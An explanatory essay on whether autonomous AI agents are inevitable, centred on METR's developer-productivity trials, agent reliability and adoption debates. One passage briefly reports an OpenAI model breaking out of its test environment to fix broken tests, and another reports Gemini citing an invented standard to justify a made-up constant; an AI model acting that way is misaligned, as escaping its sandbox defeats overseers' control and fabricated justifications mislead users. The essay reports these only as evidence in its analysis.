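# Agent unreliability and productivity studies as evidence against inevitable AI autonomy

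## What does it mean to say that autonomous AI is inevitable?

An AI agent is software that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on the results. In most current agents, a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text) chooses each step, such as which file to open, which command to run or when to stop. Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person approving, correcting or finishing its work. The inevitability claim, held by some executives, engineers and safety researchers, is that somebody will build highly autonomous AI and that it will come into wide use, whatever particular companies or governments decide.

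Sceptics cite three kinds of evidence against the claim that autonomous AI is inevitable. The first is studies of people's output with and without AI. In a 2025 trial by the evaluation organisation METR, for example, experienced programmers took longer when they used AI tools. The second is research on how AI agents fail at long tasks. The third is surveys suggesting that many companies have been slow to hand work over to AI. People use "inevitable" to make several different claims, and how much this evidence matters depends on which one it is meant to answer.

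### An agent fixes a bug

Suppose a shop's website charges sales tax twice on some orders. A programmer could ask a chatbot for likely causes and fix the bug by hand, or give the bug report to a coding agent. The agent searches the code for the tax calculation, runs the program to reproduce the fault, and edits the code, using error messages to revise it until the tests pass. It then submits a pull request, a set of code changes for review. A colleague accepts the change into the live code, asks for corrections or rejects it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, draws a similar distinction between assistants, which suggest code to a person who is writing it, and agents, which complete long tasks "semi-autonomously".

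Whoever sets up a semi-autonomous agent decides how much autonomy it has. The programmer might approve every command before it runs, review only the finished pull request, or let the agent merge its own changes and hear about them afterwards. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank such arrangements by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. They treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from what the agent is able to do. For example, an agent that can only call a calculator but works through thousands of sums unsupervised has high autonomy and very little power to act. A well-equipped agent that keeps stopping for feedback has low autonomy, even though it can do much more.

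Their definition concerns how developers intend an agent to run. Reliability studies bear on a slightly different question, how much human work remains in practice. If a programmer has to rewrite the agent's pull requests, the agent has little autonomy, whatever its settings.

Some definitions of "agent" already include autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed the field and found no accepted definition. It quotes OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and its rival Anthropic, which emphasizes a language model directing its own process and use of tools. If independence is part of the definition, then "agents will be autonomous" is true by the meaning of the words, and no study could count against it. The inevitability claim therefore has content only if an agent can be less than autonomous.

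### The case for inevitability

Stated as a chain, the argument runs as follows.

1. Training systems on outcomes yields capable agents.
2. Capable agents are worth more to their users than systems that only answer questions.
3. Competing companies and states will therefore build and deploy them.
4. If one party holds back, the others carry on, so its restraint changes nothing.

Training on outcomes here means reinforcement learning, in which developers give a model tasks with checkable results, such as tests that must pass, and adjust it so that the steps that led to success become more likely. A model that tries again after an error passes more tests than one that gives up, so the training favours persistence without anyone programming it in. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, claims that AIs "tend to get more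 driven" as training makes them more effective, and reinforcement learning is a plausible mechanism for this. The page's example is o1, an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. An incident like this is evidence that the tendency exists, but weak evidence about how dependable such a system becomes over a day's work.

The older debate was about whether agents are worth more than tools. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could remain a tool like Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best but leaves the decision to the driver. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this arrangement would not survive competition, partly because people are slow. If human approval takes up a share *h* of the time a process needs, a faster machine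 can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/*h*. In high-frequency trading, a human who accounts for half the delay limits the speedup to a factor of two, which no trading firm could accept. Human checking can also stop improving quality. In "advanced chess", played with computer assistance, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the machine to check for blunders. Later players, not all of them grandmasters, left most of the play to the machine and picked among its suggestions. According to Gwern, by around 2007 human mistakes, even misclicks, increasingly decided games.

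The other part of Gwern's argument is about intelligence. An agent can always imitate a tool by only answering, so in principle it can never do worse, given enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. It can also choose what to learn from. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting the moves in human games, but became superhuman only by playing against itself. This part of the argument has had a mixed record since. Language models acquired most of their breadth from plain text prediction, the sort of training Gwern expected to fall behind, and developers added reinforcement learning afterwards.

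Gwern concludes that users will systematically prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse". Unreliability matters to the argument because of that condition. An agent that avoids the delay of involving a human is still a poor choice if it breaks the tax calculation in some new way one time in five and nobody notices until the accounts are due. Gwern also grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop adoption in places, though he adds that "the pressure will always be there".

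Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, state most bluntly that autonomous AI is inevitable. They write for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they consider the choice between agents that replace workers and tools that assist them a false one. Even with vacuums, they argue, each room still needs a cleaner, whereas a thousand cleaning robots can clean a thousand rooms. They also argue that inventions arrive when their prerequisites do, which is why Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886 on opposite sides of the Atlantic. In their view, societies can forgo a technology that has good substitutes, as the United States largely did with nuclear power, but they do not forgo one that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, such as nuclear weapons, and barriers only delay it.

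Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, answered Barnett and colleagues that same month in *Technocalvinism*. He objects that their position is unfalsifiable, since whenever people decline a technology, the position's defenders can say that the advantage was not decisive. Barnett and colleagues do treat human cloning roughly this way, arguing that its benefits would take decades or centuries to arrive, so one generation's abstention proves little. Drago also remarks that people who believe an outcome is inevitable have no need to recruit for it, and Mechanize's essay ends with a job advertisement. This point is weaker than it looks, because Barnett and colleagues say openly that the date can be influenced, and a company may reasonably hire to get there first.

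People inside the industry have lately argued most about the claim that restraint is futile. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that even a substantial slowdown was untenable, because authoritarian countries would keep going. By September he was calling for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In between, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They said that nobody yet has the technical means or the institutions to set the pace for the whole field, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop both.

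None of these proposals abandons agents. Amodei expects that progress "will still seem fast", so even if his plan succeeded completely, the long-run claim of Barnett and colleagues could still be true. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, goes further and argues that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others, and so helps decide which ones make money. He disputes the competitive step because he thinks policy produces the incentives.

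### Capable, adopted, unsupervised

The claim that autonomous AI is inevitable can mean at least three things. The capability claim is that agents will become able to do long and difficult work. The adoption claim is that companies will use them widely. The delegation claim is that people will let them act without supervision. Each can be true while the next is false. For example, a company may have an excellent coding agent available and not buy it, or buy it for every programmer and still require a human to approve every pull request.

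Authors differ in which of the three claims they assert. A post on the forum LessWrong, *AGI isn't just a technology*, has a section headed "Agency seems inevitable", by which the author, who cites Gwern, mainly means that people will not stop short of building fully agentic systems. Altman's best-known forecast concerned adoption. In January 2025 he wrote in *Reflections*, a post on his blog, that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". The forecast is hedged and does not claim inevitability, but it has a date and an observable result, which most statements in this debate lack. A year later the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, treated the forecast as wrong and recalled that OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, had also promised a ChatGPT that would fill out paperwork and book hotel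 rooms. Barnett and colleagues assert all three claims, because an agent that fully substitutes for a worker has to be capable, in use and unsupervised.

The sceptics' evidence bears on different parts of the inevitability claim. Productivity trials bear on whether AI is worth more than the alternative, and so on adoption. They are weaker evidence about capability, since an agent may fix a bug correctly and still save no time for an expert who would have fixed it in ten minutes. Many of them also measure a person working with an AI assistant rather than an agent working alone. Failure on long tasks bears directly on capability and even more on delegation, because a person who cannot predict which pull requests are wrong has to check all of them. Slow uptake by companies counts against the step from "valuable" to "deployed", at least on timing. None of the three is much evidence about whether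 governments or companies can hold back together. That is a political question, and better agents would strengthen the temptation to defect.

Feng and colleagues show that a developer can build a capable agent and still limit its autonomy, a point about design that also applies to delegation. Gwern's argument is about what then happens to that developer's market share. Both may be right, in which case the outcome would depend on how much customers will pay for human checks.

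### Ceiling or lag

A ceiling is a limit that persists as models improve and users gain experience. A lag is a delay before what systems can do affects work, and it shrinks with time or better models. In the shop example, a ceiling would mean that successive models keep failing on bugs that require unwritten knowledge of how the business handles refunds. A lag would mean that the agent could do the job today but the security team has not yet given it access to the code. According to Chen and Stratton, such delays are routine because firms gather information, get security and legal approval and run a small pilot before adopting a coding tool, and the time this takes varies a good deal between firms.

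Distinguishing a lag in delegating work to AI from a ceiling on it takes the same measurement repeated over several years and several generations of models, because the two look alike in a single study. Only a ceiling would contradict Barnett and colleagues, who already expect AI merely to assist people in the short run because its capabilities are limited. In lines from his January essay that Lockwood copied into his notes, Amodei dismisses the recurring belief that AI is "hitting a wall" and describes a smooth rise in cognitive ability underneath the changes of mood. But a smooth rise in ability is compatible with a ceiling on delegation if people keep checking AI's work because of, say, legal liability.

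Studies in this area often use three measurement tools. The first is the randomised controlled trial, which assigns people or tasks to conditions by chance. If programmers who like AI use it and the others do not, comparing the two groups mixes the effect of the tool with the differences between the people. If a coin toss decides whether each bug is fixed with or without AI, then over enough bugs the two groups will be similar in everything except the tool, so a difference in average time can be attributed to it.

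Chen and Stratton could not randomly assign whole companies to use AI, so they compared how output changed at firms that had adopted it with how output changed over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted it or never did. This method, known as difference-in-differences, is reliable only if output in both groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. But it covers real firms at a scale that trials rarely reach, with about 300 million recorded work events.

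Any such estimate comes with a confidence interval, the range of effects that the data leave plausible. If a study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true value. The width of the interval matters as much as its centre. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of coding agents on employment, either for all of a firm's staff or for its engineers alone. For all staff, their data exclude a fall of more than 2.9%, which is informative. For engineers, they exclude only a fall of more than 13.8%, so the loss of one engineer in ten would still fit the data. A finding of "no significant effect" can mean either that the effect is small or that the study was too imprecise to detect it.

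METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR determines how long a set of tasks takes skilled people, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of success rate against human time. In a passage excerpted on a link blog (skybrian, 2026), Amodei cited METR's assessment that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four human hours of work with 50% reliability. METR has since reported longer horizons for newer models.

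A 50% horizon of four hours means that the agent fixes about half of the bugs that would take a skilled programmer four hours, whether the agent itself takes minutes or all night. The horizon is shorter at an 80% success rate, and much shorter at the rate a company would want before letting an agent change its tax software unreviewed. A rising 50% horizon is therefore good evidence for the capability claim but leaves the delegation claim largely open.

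## Did AI tools slow experienced developers down in 2025?

AI tools slowed experienced developers in the one setting where METR measured their effect. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports that 16 programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, but believed it had saved them time. They were using early-2025 tools on code they had known for years, so the result may not apply to newer tools or unfamiliar code.

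### Real tasks and a coin toss

METR recruited regular contributors to large open-source projects, including scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and GHC, a compiler for the Haskell programming language. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had, on average, worked on their own project for five years and made about 1,500 recorded changes to it. METR paid them $150 an hour.

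Each developer listed tasks that the project needed anyway, such as bug fixes and new features, and split up any likely to take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether AI was allowed on that task, which put 136 tasks in the AI group and 110 in the other. (METR had assigned 25 early tasks by a slightly different random method, and leaving them out gives a slowdown of 20%.) Some earlier studies counted lines of code or pull requests, which can rise simply because AI writes wordier code or because people divide the same work into smaller pieces. In this trial, developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI on it.

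On tasks that allowed AI, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat window and coding agent, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. On the other tasks, they could use a search engine but no generative AI. Sean Goedecke, a blogger who often complains about AI studies, praised this one in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, partly because it tested state-of-the-art tools when many studies still relied on older models.

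The developers recorded their screens, submitted each change for review as they normally would, and reported how long they had actively worked on it before and after the review. These times included work on the reviewer's corrections but not time spent waiting for the review.

Because tasks ranged from minutes to hours, METR estimated a proportional effect, using a regression on the logarithm of time:

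log *T* = α + β · *AI* + δ · log *F* + ε

Here *T* is the time a task took, *AI* is 1 for tasks randomly assigned to allow AI and 0 for the others, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so a slowdown of 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.174. The forecast serves as a measure of difficulty. By chance, the AI tasks were slightly harder, judging by developers' average forecasts of 116 minutes for them without AI and 106 for the others. Comparing average times directly would give a slowdown of 34%, which falls to 19% after adjusting for difficulty.

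### A slowdown that felt like a speedup

With AI, tasks took between 2% and 39% longer (95% confidence interval). This is evidence against AI having saved this group time overall, but the interval is too wide to show clearly whether the slowdown was trivial or severe. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI.

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers' average forecast implied that AI would cut the time to 76 minutes. After the study, their overall estimates implied 80 minutes, but the measured effect was equivalent to 119. METR also described the study design to 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts, whose average predictions were even further off, at 61 and 62 minutes respectively.

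The developers' forecasts of task times correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. They also had some sense of where AI would help, since they lost no time on the tasks where they had forecast savings of a third or more. But they misjudged AI's overall effect on their speed, and doing the tasks barely corrected them.

One participant explained on his blog, domenic.me, how this could happen. He maintains jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser's engine in JavaScript. Over about a month of weekends he completed 19 tasks, nine of them with AI. Repetitive work, such as writing many similar tests, was more fun with an agent because he made a game of getting it to do everything with as little intervention as possible. He did not think the work went faster. He found from his notes that he had lost a lot of time to missteps, whereas on the tasks without AI he had simply written code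 he understood.

Some other developers told METR that working with AI took less effort, although one noticed no difference, and 69% of the group kept using Cursor after the study ended. That figure makes it harder to use the trial as evidence against the claim that AI autonomy is inevitable. People may adopt a tool because it makes their work easier, or because they wrongly believe it makes them faster, so a slowdown does not show that adoption will stall. For the same reasons, wide adoption is poor evidence that a tool saves time.

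### Twenty-one possible causes

Becker and colleagues checked 21 possible explanations for the slowdown against surveys, interviews, screen recordings and subsets of the data. They judged five likely, six unlikely and ten unclear. They warn that the subsets are too small to support firm conclusions about any single cause.

The six unlikely explanations mostly concern whether the trial itself produced the slowdown. Unfamiliarity with the Cursor editor is an unlikely cause, because developers who used similar editors in both conditions still took 24% longer with AI. Developers also mostly followed the rules on AI use. AI appeared in 3 of 54 labelled recordings of tasks where it was forbidden, and went unused in 16.4% of recordings where it was allowed. Abandoned tasks did not bias the comparison, since developers who finished everything METR had assigned them were still 21% slower. Self-reported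 times closely matched the recordings, with a slowdown of 24% by the developers' own figures and 25% by video length for the same tasks. About an eighth of the tasks had not been through review when the study closed, so METR filled in the average review time. It also tested lopsided assumptions, an hour for one condition and nothing for the other, and the slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%. Other statistical models gave similar answers. Outdated AI is also an unlikely explanation, because the developers mostly used models at or near the frontier of the time.

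Of the five likely causes, over-optimism explains only why developers kept using AI that slowed them down. They could always decline to use it, so developers with accurate beliefs should never have ended up slower than without it. Some other cause must explain why the tools slowed them down. The remaining four concern how well the tools suited the setting: the developers' familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the low reliability of the AI's output, and the unwritten knowledge that good changes depend on.

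The clearest evidence concerned the AI's reliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's code generations. Three quarters of developers said they read every line of AI-written code, all said they had to modify it, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. One wasted at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the result and did the work by hand.

METR's labellers classified 143 hours of screen recordings at a resolution of about ten seconds, and the analysis used the 84 hours with sound recordings. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting for output and reviewing it. They were also idle somewhat more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time on AI tasks, and waiting took about 4%. On a 119-minute task, together they take roughly 15 minutes,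 not counting prompting. This is a rough estimate, because AI also saved some typing and the labellers started with the shorter recordings, but it is of the same order as the slowdown.

The unwritten knowledge is harder to measure, but there are examples of it. One developer explained that the model could not know that an odd line had to stay for backwards compatibility, and that this is hard to put in a prompt. On jsdom, the agents ignored conventions visible in neighbouring files, such as linking to the bug at the top of its test. They also relied on outdated knowledge of web standards when the current text was available. Google's Gemini kept adding a numeric constant that is not in the standard, with an invented value of 16, and justified it by citing a "combined, effective standard".

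AI tools are less useful to developers who know the code well because those developers have less time to save. Suppose a task takes *H* minutes by hand, and an attempt with AI takes *c* minutes of prompting, waiting and checking and works with probability *p*. If the developer does the task by hand after a failure, the expected time is *c* + (1 − *p*)*H*, so the attempt saves time on average only when *c* is less than *pH*. With *p* at 44%, an attempt on a 100-minute task must take under 44 minutes to save time. For a maintainer who could do the same task in 20 minutes, the attempt must take under 9, even though there is just as much code to check. The 44% is the acceptance rate for single suggestions, not the success rate for whole tasks, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

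Among the ten unclear explanations for the slowdown, lower-quality first drafts may have played a small part. Developers spent an average of 15 minutes on corrections after review with AI and 9 without, but that difference could easily be chance. Becker and colleagues also note that Cursor normally generates only a few thousand tokens (fragments of words) at a time. Running many attempts in parallel and picking the best might have worked better, they suggest, but the trial didn't test this.

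### Why earlier trials found large gains

Two earlier randomised trials had found that AI substantially reduced programming time. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests lines and whole functions as a programmer types. (Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or Microsoft Research, and GitHub sells Copilot.) In 2022 they hired 95 freelance programmers and asked each to write the same small JavaScript program, a toy web server that reads a request and returns the right file or error code. The task was complete when the code passed twelve tests, which everyone could see in advance. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the control group's 161.

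The Copilot users also misjudged their gain, but they underestimated it, putting it at 35%. Developers therefore do not always overestimate their gains, and subtracting a fixed amount from self-reports would not reliably correct them.

Google's trial came closer to ordinary work. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 of the company's engineers the same task, adding a logging service to ten files that none of them had seen before. Half could use three AI features in Google's own editor, which completed code, adjusted pasted code and turned plain-English requests into edits. Engineers with these features took 96 minutes on average, and the rest took 114. After adjusting for seniority, hours of daily coding and use of AI tools, the estimated time saving was 21%, with an interval from 40% faster to 3% slower. Only the unadjusted difference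 was statistically significant. The researchers acknowledge a risk of bias because they were evaluating their own team's tools.

| Trial | People | Work | AI tools | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers | One small new program | Copilot, 2022 | 55.8% less | 21% to 89% less |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | One set change to unfamiliar files | Three editor features, 2024 | 21% less | 40% less to 3% more |
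| Becker and colleagues | 16 open-source contributors | 246 real tasks in their own projects | Mostly Cursor with Claude, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |

The tools improved from one trial to the next while the measured benefit shrank, so the quality of the AI cannot be the main reason the results differ. All three results can be right if differences in the work explain the gap.

Familiarity with the particular code explains the differences between these studies better than general experience, the usual explanation. Peng and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced programmers, though the evidence was borderline. Google's senior engineers, if anything, gained more from AI than its junior ones, but that difference was well within chance. The freelancers started from a nearly empty project, and Google's engineers worked in files they did not know, whereas METR's developers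 already knew where everything was. Within METR's trial, too, the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task a developer had done many times, and on those that needed little documentation. The tools were useful when the work was unfamiliar. One developer, new to a feature of the version-control system Git, estimated that the job would have taken three more hours without AI.

The trials also had different standards for finished work. In the two earlier trials, a task was complete when tests passed. METR's developers had to produce work their project would accept, which included writing documentation and tests and following the house style. Becker and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet without human help could often get the core of such a task right but leave out those other parts. Its work would count as a success in a trial that required only a working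 core, but a maintainer would find it unfinished.

Codebase size probably matters too, since developers reported that AI did worse in large and tangled code, and one described an agent that began editing unrelated parts of a file. But the three trials differ in task, codebase, people, tools and year, so comparing them cannot show how much each factor contributes.

### Objections to the trial

The study had only 16 developers, but it randomly assigned tasks, so each developer's work with AI can be compared with the same person's work without it. The relevant sample size for the effect on these 16 is therefore the 246 tasks. Sixteen people are too few to represent programmers in general, and METR did not choose them at random. The result is also somewhat fragile statistically. Methods that allow for similarity among one person's tasks gave similar intervals, but one that redraws both developers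 and tasks at random gave a somewhat wider one, and an interval with a lower end of 2% does not have to widen much to include zero.

The jsdom maintainer wondered whether he had been unlucky with his tasks. He had estimated 30 minutes for a performance fix and an hour for a batch of tests, but with AI each took over four hours. He decided this was the wrong way to look at it, because he had both overestimated and underestimated tasks, with and without AI, and only the pooled result could average out those errors.

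Critics have also suggested that inexperience with the tools caused the slowdown. Nearly all the developers had used chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among those who had, and no improvement when they excluded each person's first eight AI tasks. One developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience appeared to be about 25% faster with AI, which could have meant that the skill takes a long time to acquire. After publication, a second developer told METR that their hours had been misreported and were really over 100. That developer was slower with AI, and including both moves the estimated effect for experienced users to roughly zero. One participant, writing on domenic.me, dismisses the objection because agent mode "is just not that hard to learn". But he also says he wrote no standing instructions for the agent on his project,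 because the effort would not be worthwhile for nine tasks. The trial makes beginners' inexperience an unlikely cause of the slowdown, but it provides almost no evidence about people with hundreds of hours of practice and a setup tuned to their own code.

The choice of tasks is a more serious problem. Participants said the tasks were typical of their work but on the small side. One has since said that he held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, along with large, open-ended ones that were hard to define in advance. If AI saves the most time on those tasks, the trial missed those gains. Becker and colleagues reply that AI should also do best on small, well-defined tasks, though they concede that experts do well on them too, and they do not settle which way the bias runs. The choice of participants may also have biased the trial, since heavy users of AI had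 a reason to avoid a study that would bar them from using it on half their tasks. No one raised this during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that it would put him off joining again, and METR (2026) reports that such refusals seriously distorted its next experiment.

The developers earned the same hourly rate with and without AI, so dawdling for extra pay could explain the slowdown only if they did more of it when using AI. Becker and colleagues considered bonuses for finished tasks but rejected them, because developers might then have split up the work or lowered their standards.

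The developers may also have done more work in the extra time they took with AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour that the work was forecast to take when they could use AI, but the difference was not statistically significant and may reflect wordier code. Those who felt that AI had enlarged their tasks were slowed less than the others, the opposite of what this explanation predicts, though that finding relies on their own impressions.

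The jsdom maintainer's strongest reservation is that he and the agent worked on one task at a time, so he lost time whenever it got stuck in a loop over formatting errors. He would now write detailed descriptions of all nine tasks, have agents work on them in parallel, and review one while the others ran. The trial did not test that arrangement, and the gain would depend on how much review each result still needed.

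### What METR did not claim

METR (2025) wrote a month after publication that people are likely to misinterpret surprising results like this one, and that it had thought hard about how to present it. In the paper, Becker and colleagues list conclusions that readers should not draw. They do not claim that AI fails to speed up most programmers or people in other occupations, or that these 16 developers could not have done better with more practice, better prompts or a model trained on their project. They estimate that some of the 16 were faster with AI, and they think their results are quite compatible with large time savings on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

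Agents could already do the core of many of the study's tasks on their own, so METR's researchers thought significant speedups in the same setting might come soon if progress continued at its recent pace, which they called plausible but not guaranteed. Most of the tasks dated from February and March 2025, before the release of Claude 4 Opus. In August, METR started a second experiment with more developers and newer tools.

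## Are developers still slowed down by newer AI tools?

Newer AI tools probably no longer slow developers down, although nobody has a reliable figure for how much time they save. METR's second experiment suggested a modest speedup among experienced open-source developers. But METR does not trust the size of the result, because some developers refused to work without AI and others withheld tasks they did not want to risk doing by hand. Researchers have since tried other methods, including surveys and logs of people's sessions with agents. Several of these suggest much larger gains, but they mostly measure time saved, which can be much greater than the gain in useful work.

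### The second experiment

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that METR began in August 2025. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, who had a median of ten years' experience and worked in 143 code repositories. Ten of them had taken part in the first trial, and METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The procedure was much the same as before, but the tools had changed, as more open-source developers took up agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex during 2025.

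The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes a speedup by itself.

The change since the first trial is somewhat stronger evidence. If the two estimates are independent, the swing from 19% slower to 18% faster is a little over two standard errors, and chance alone would produce a change that large about one time in forty. But the first estimate covers all 16 original developers, and only ten of them chose to return. The comparison also can't separate the effect of better tools from that of several more months of practice with them. METR concluded, partly from conversations with participants, that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but considers its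 data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

### The people and tasks that stayed out

METR worries most about selection effects, the distortions that arise when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. More developers than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even though METR was paying them to work on tasks they chose themselves. METR attributes most of the refusals to higher expectations of AI, but thinks its cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also contributed.

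Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand, because it would be painful if such a task were randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

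An invented example shows how withheld tasks push the estimate towards zero. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take her 100 minutes by hand. AI cuts six of them to 95 minutes and the other four, which are long stretches of routine code, to 30. Her total falls from 1,000 minutes to 690, a saving of 31%. But she dreads writing routine code by hand, so she submits only the other six tasks. The experiment then measures a saving of 5%, from 100 minutes to 95 per task. If she had withheld only two of the four, the estimate would still have fallen to 21%.

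If a colleague also has ten 100-minute tasks but refuses to take part because AI halves the time on all of them, the measured saving is still 5%. Together, the two of them would need 2,000 minutes by hand and 1,190 with AI, a saving of about 40%. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks that enter the experiment, but it provides no information about the others.

The bias makes the estimates understate AI's effect only if developers can tell which tasks AI would speed up most. The first trial suggested that they can, to some extent, even though they misjudged AI's overall effect. METR therefore thinks the true effect is probably larger than its estimates. It also thinks the bias is limited because only a minority of developers and tasks are missing, though the missing developers probably include the heaviest users of AI, who may be of most interest.

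METR also found some smaller problems. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people gave up on the tasks that would have taken longest, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. Agents also made time harder to record, because developers often did unrelated work while an agent ran. Someone who spends five minutes instructing an agent and 40 on another job could reasonably report five minutes or 45. Some participants also said the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote, which could distort the comparison in either direction.

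### How much do the gains vary?

Readers could fairly suspect METR of using selection to explain away a disappointing number. Selection can hide a large effect only if AI saves a larger share of time for some developers or tasks than for others. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger TFD looked for that variation in METR's published data and estimated a speedup of 6% for the whole sample. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted, before random assignment, that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the other tasks.

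TFD also fitted a model with a separate effect for each developer. The average estimated speedup was 7%, and the highest for any one developer was 25%. The model pulls individual estimates towards the group average because about 14 tasks per person is too few to measure anyone precisely.

TFD then made a rough adjustment for selection. It assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing, that the missing tasks resembled those with large predicted savings, and that the missing developers resembled the one with the highest speedup. The adjusted speedup was 20%. TFD deliberately leaned towards high numbers, so this is not its best guess. It also chose the one-hour threshold partly because that produced a larger contrast, and it reported no confidence intervals, so the variation could partly be chance. The true speedup could still be higher than 20%, because the calculation models missing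 developers on a participant, and those who refused might gain far more than any participant did.

Still, the exercise makes METR's explanation more plausible, since AI does seem to help more on the tasks that developers were most tempted to withhold. It also suggests that moderate selection would turn a 6% speedup into about 20%, not the doubling or tripling that many users report.

### Faster at what?

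Task substitution explains part of the gap between trial results and users' impressions. When AI makes some kinds of work easier, people do more of them, including work they would never have done by hand. Some developers in the second experiment told METR that agents had changed which tasks they attempted in this way.

METR (2026) distinguishes three measures of uplift, the factor by which AI raises a person's output or cuts the time a task takes. Uplift on old tasks is the time saved on the work people did before AI. Uplift on new tasks is the time saved on the work they do now that AI is available. Uplift in value is the increase in what their work is worth. In one of METR's examples, an engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents and pull requests. AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, but a document still takes an hour.

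| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents per day | 4 | 4 |
| Pull requests per day | 0.8 | 4 |
| Hours to do the "before" work | 8 | 4.8 |
| Hours to do the "with AI" work | 24 | 8 |

Uplift on old tasks is 8 ÷ 4.8, or about 1.7, and uplift on new tasks is 24 ÷ 8, or 3. To calculate uplift in value, METR assumes that a day's work is worth the square root of documents × pull requests, so the engineer needs some of both. The day's value rises by a factor of about 2.2, from √(4 × 0.8) to √(4 × 4).

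The value of the engineer's work rises by more than the old-task figure because the engineer can shift towards work that now takes less time. It rises by less than the new-task figure because that figure counts every extra pull request as five hours saved, although the engineer never thought most of them worth five hours. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that someone does only because AI has made it quick.

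This ordering holds when people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. The first trial gives reason to doubt that they know this, and METR acknowledges that mistaken beliefs could reverse the ordering. METR places its experiments somewhere between old tasks and new ones, because the developers picked their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI.

Substitution can also mislead people who generalise from the tasks users bring to a chatbot. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that Anthropic's Claude chatbot raises aggregate productivity by about 17%. They found that people regularly use it for about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time those tasks take by 80%, a fivefold speedup, so the gain is roughly 0.11 × ln 5. METR thinks this estimate is probably too high. A clerk may get a fivefold speedup on the memos she gives to Claude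 because she chooses the kind it does well, while her other memos take as long as before.

### Transcripts, questionnaires and merged code

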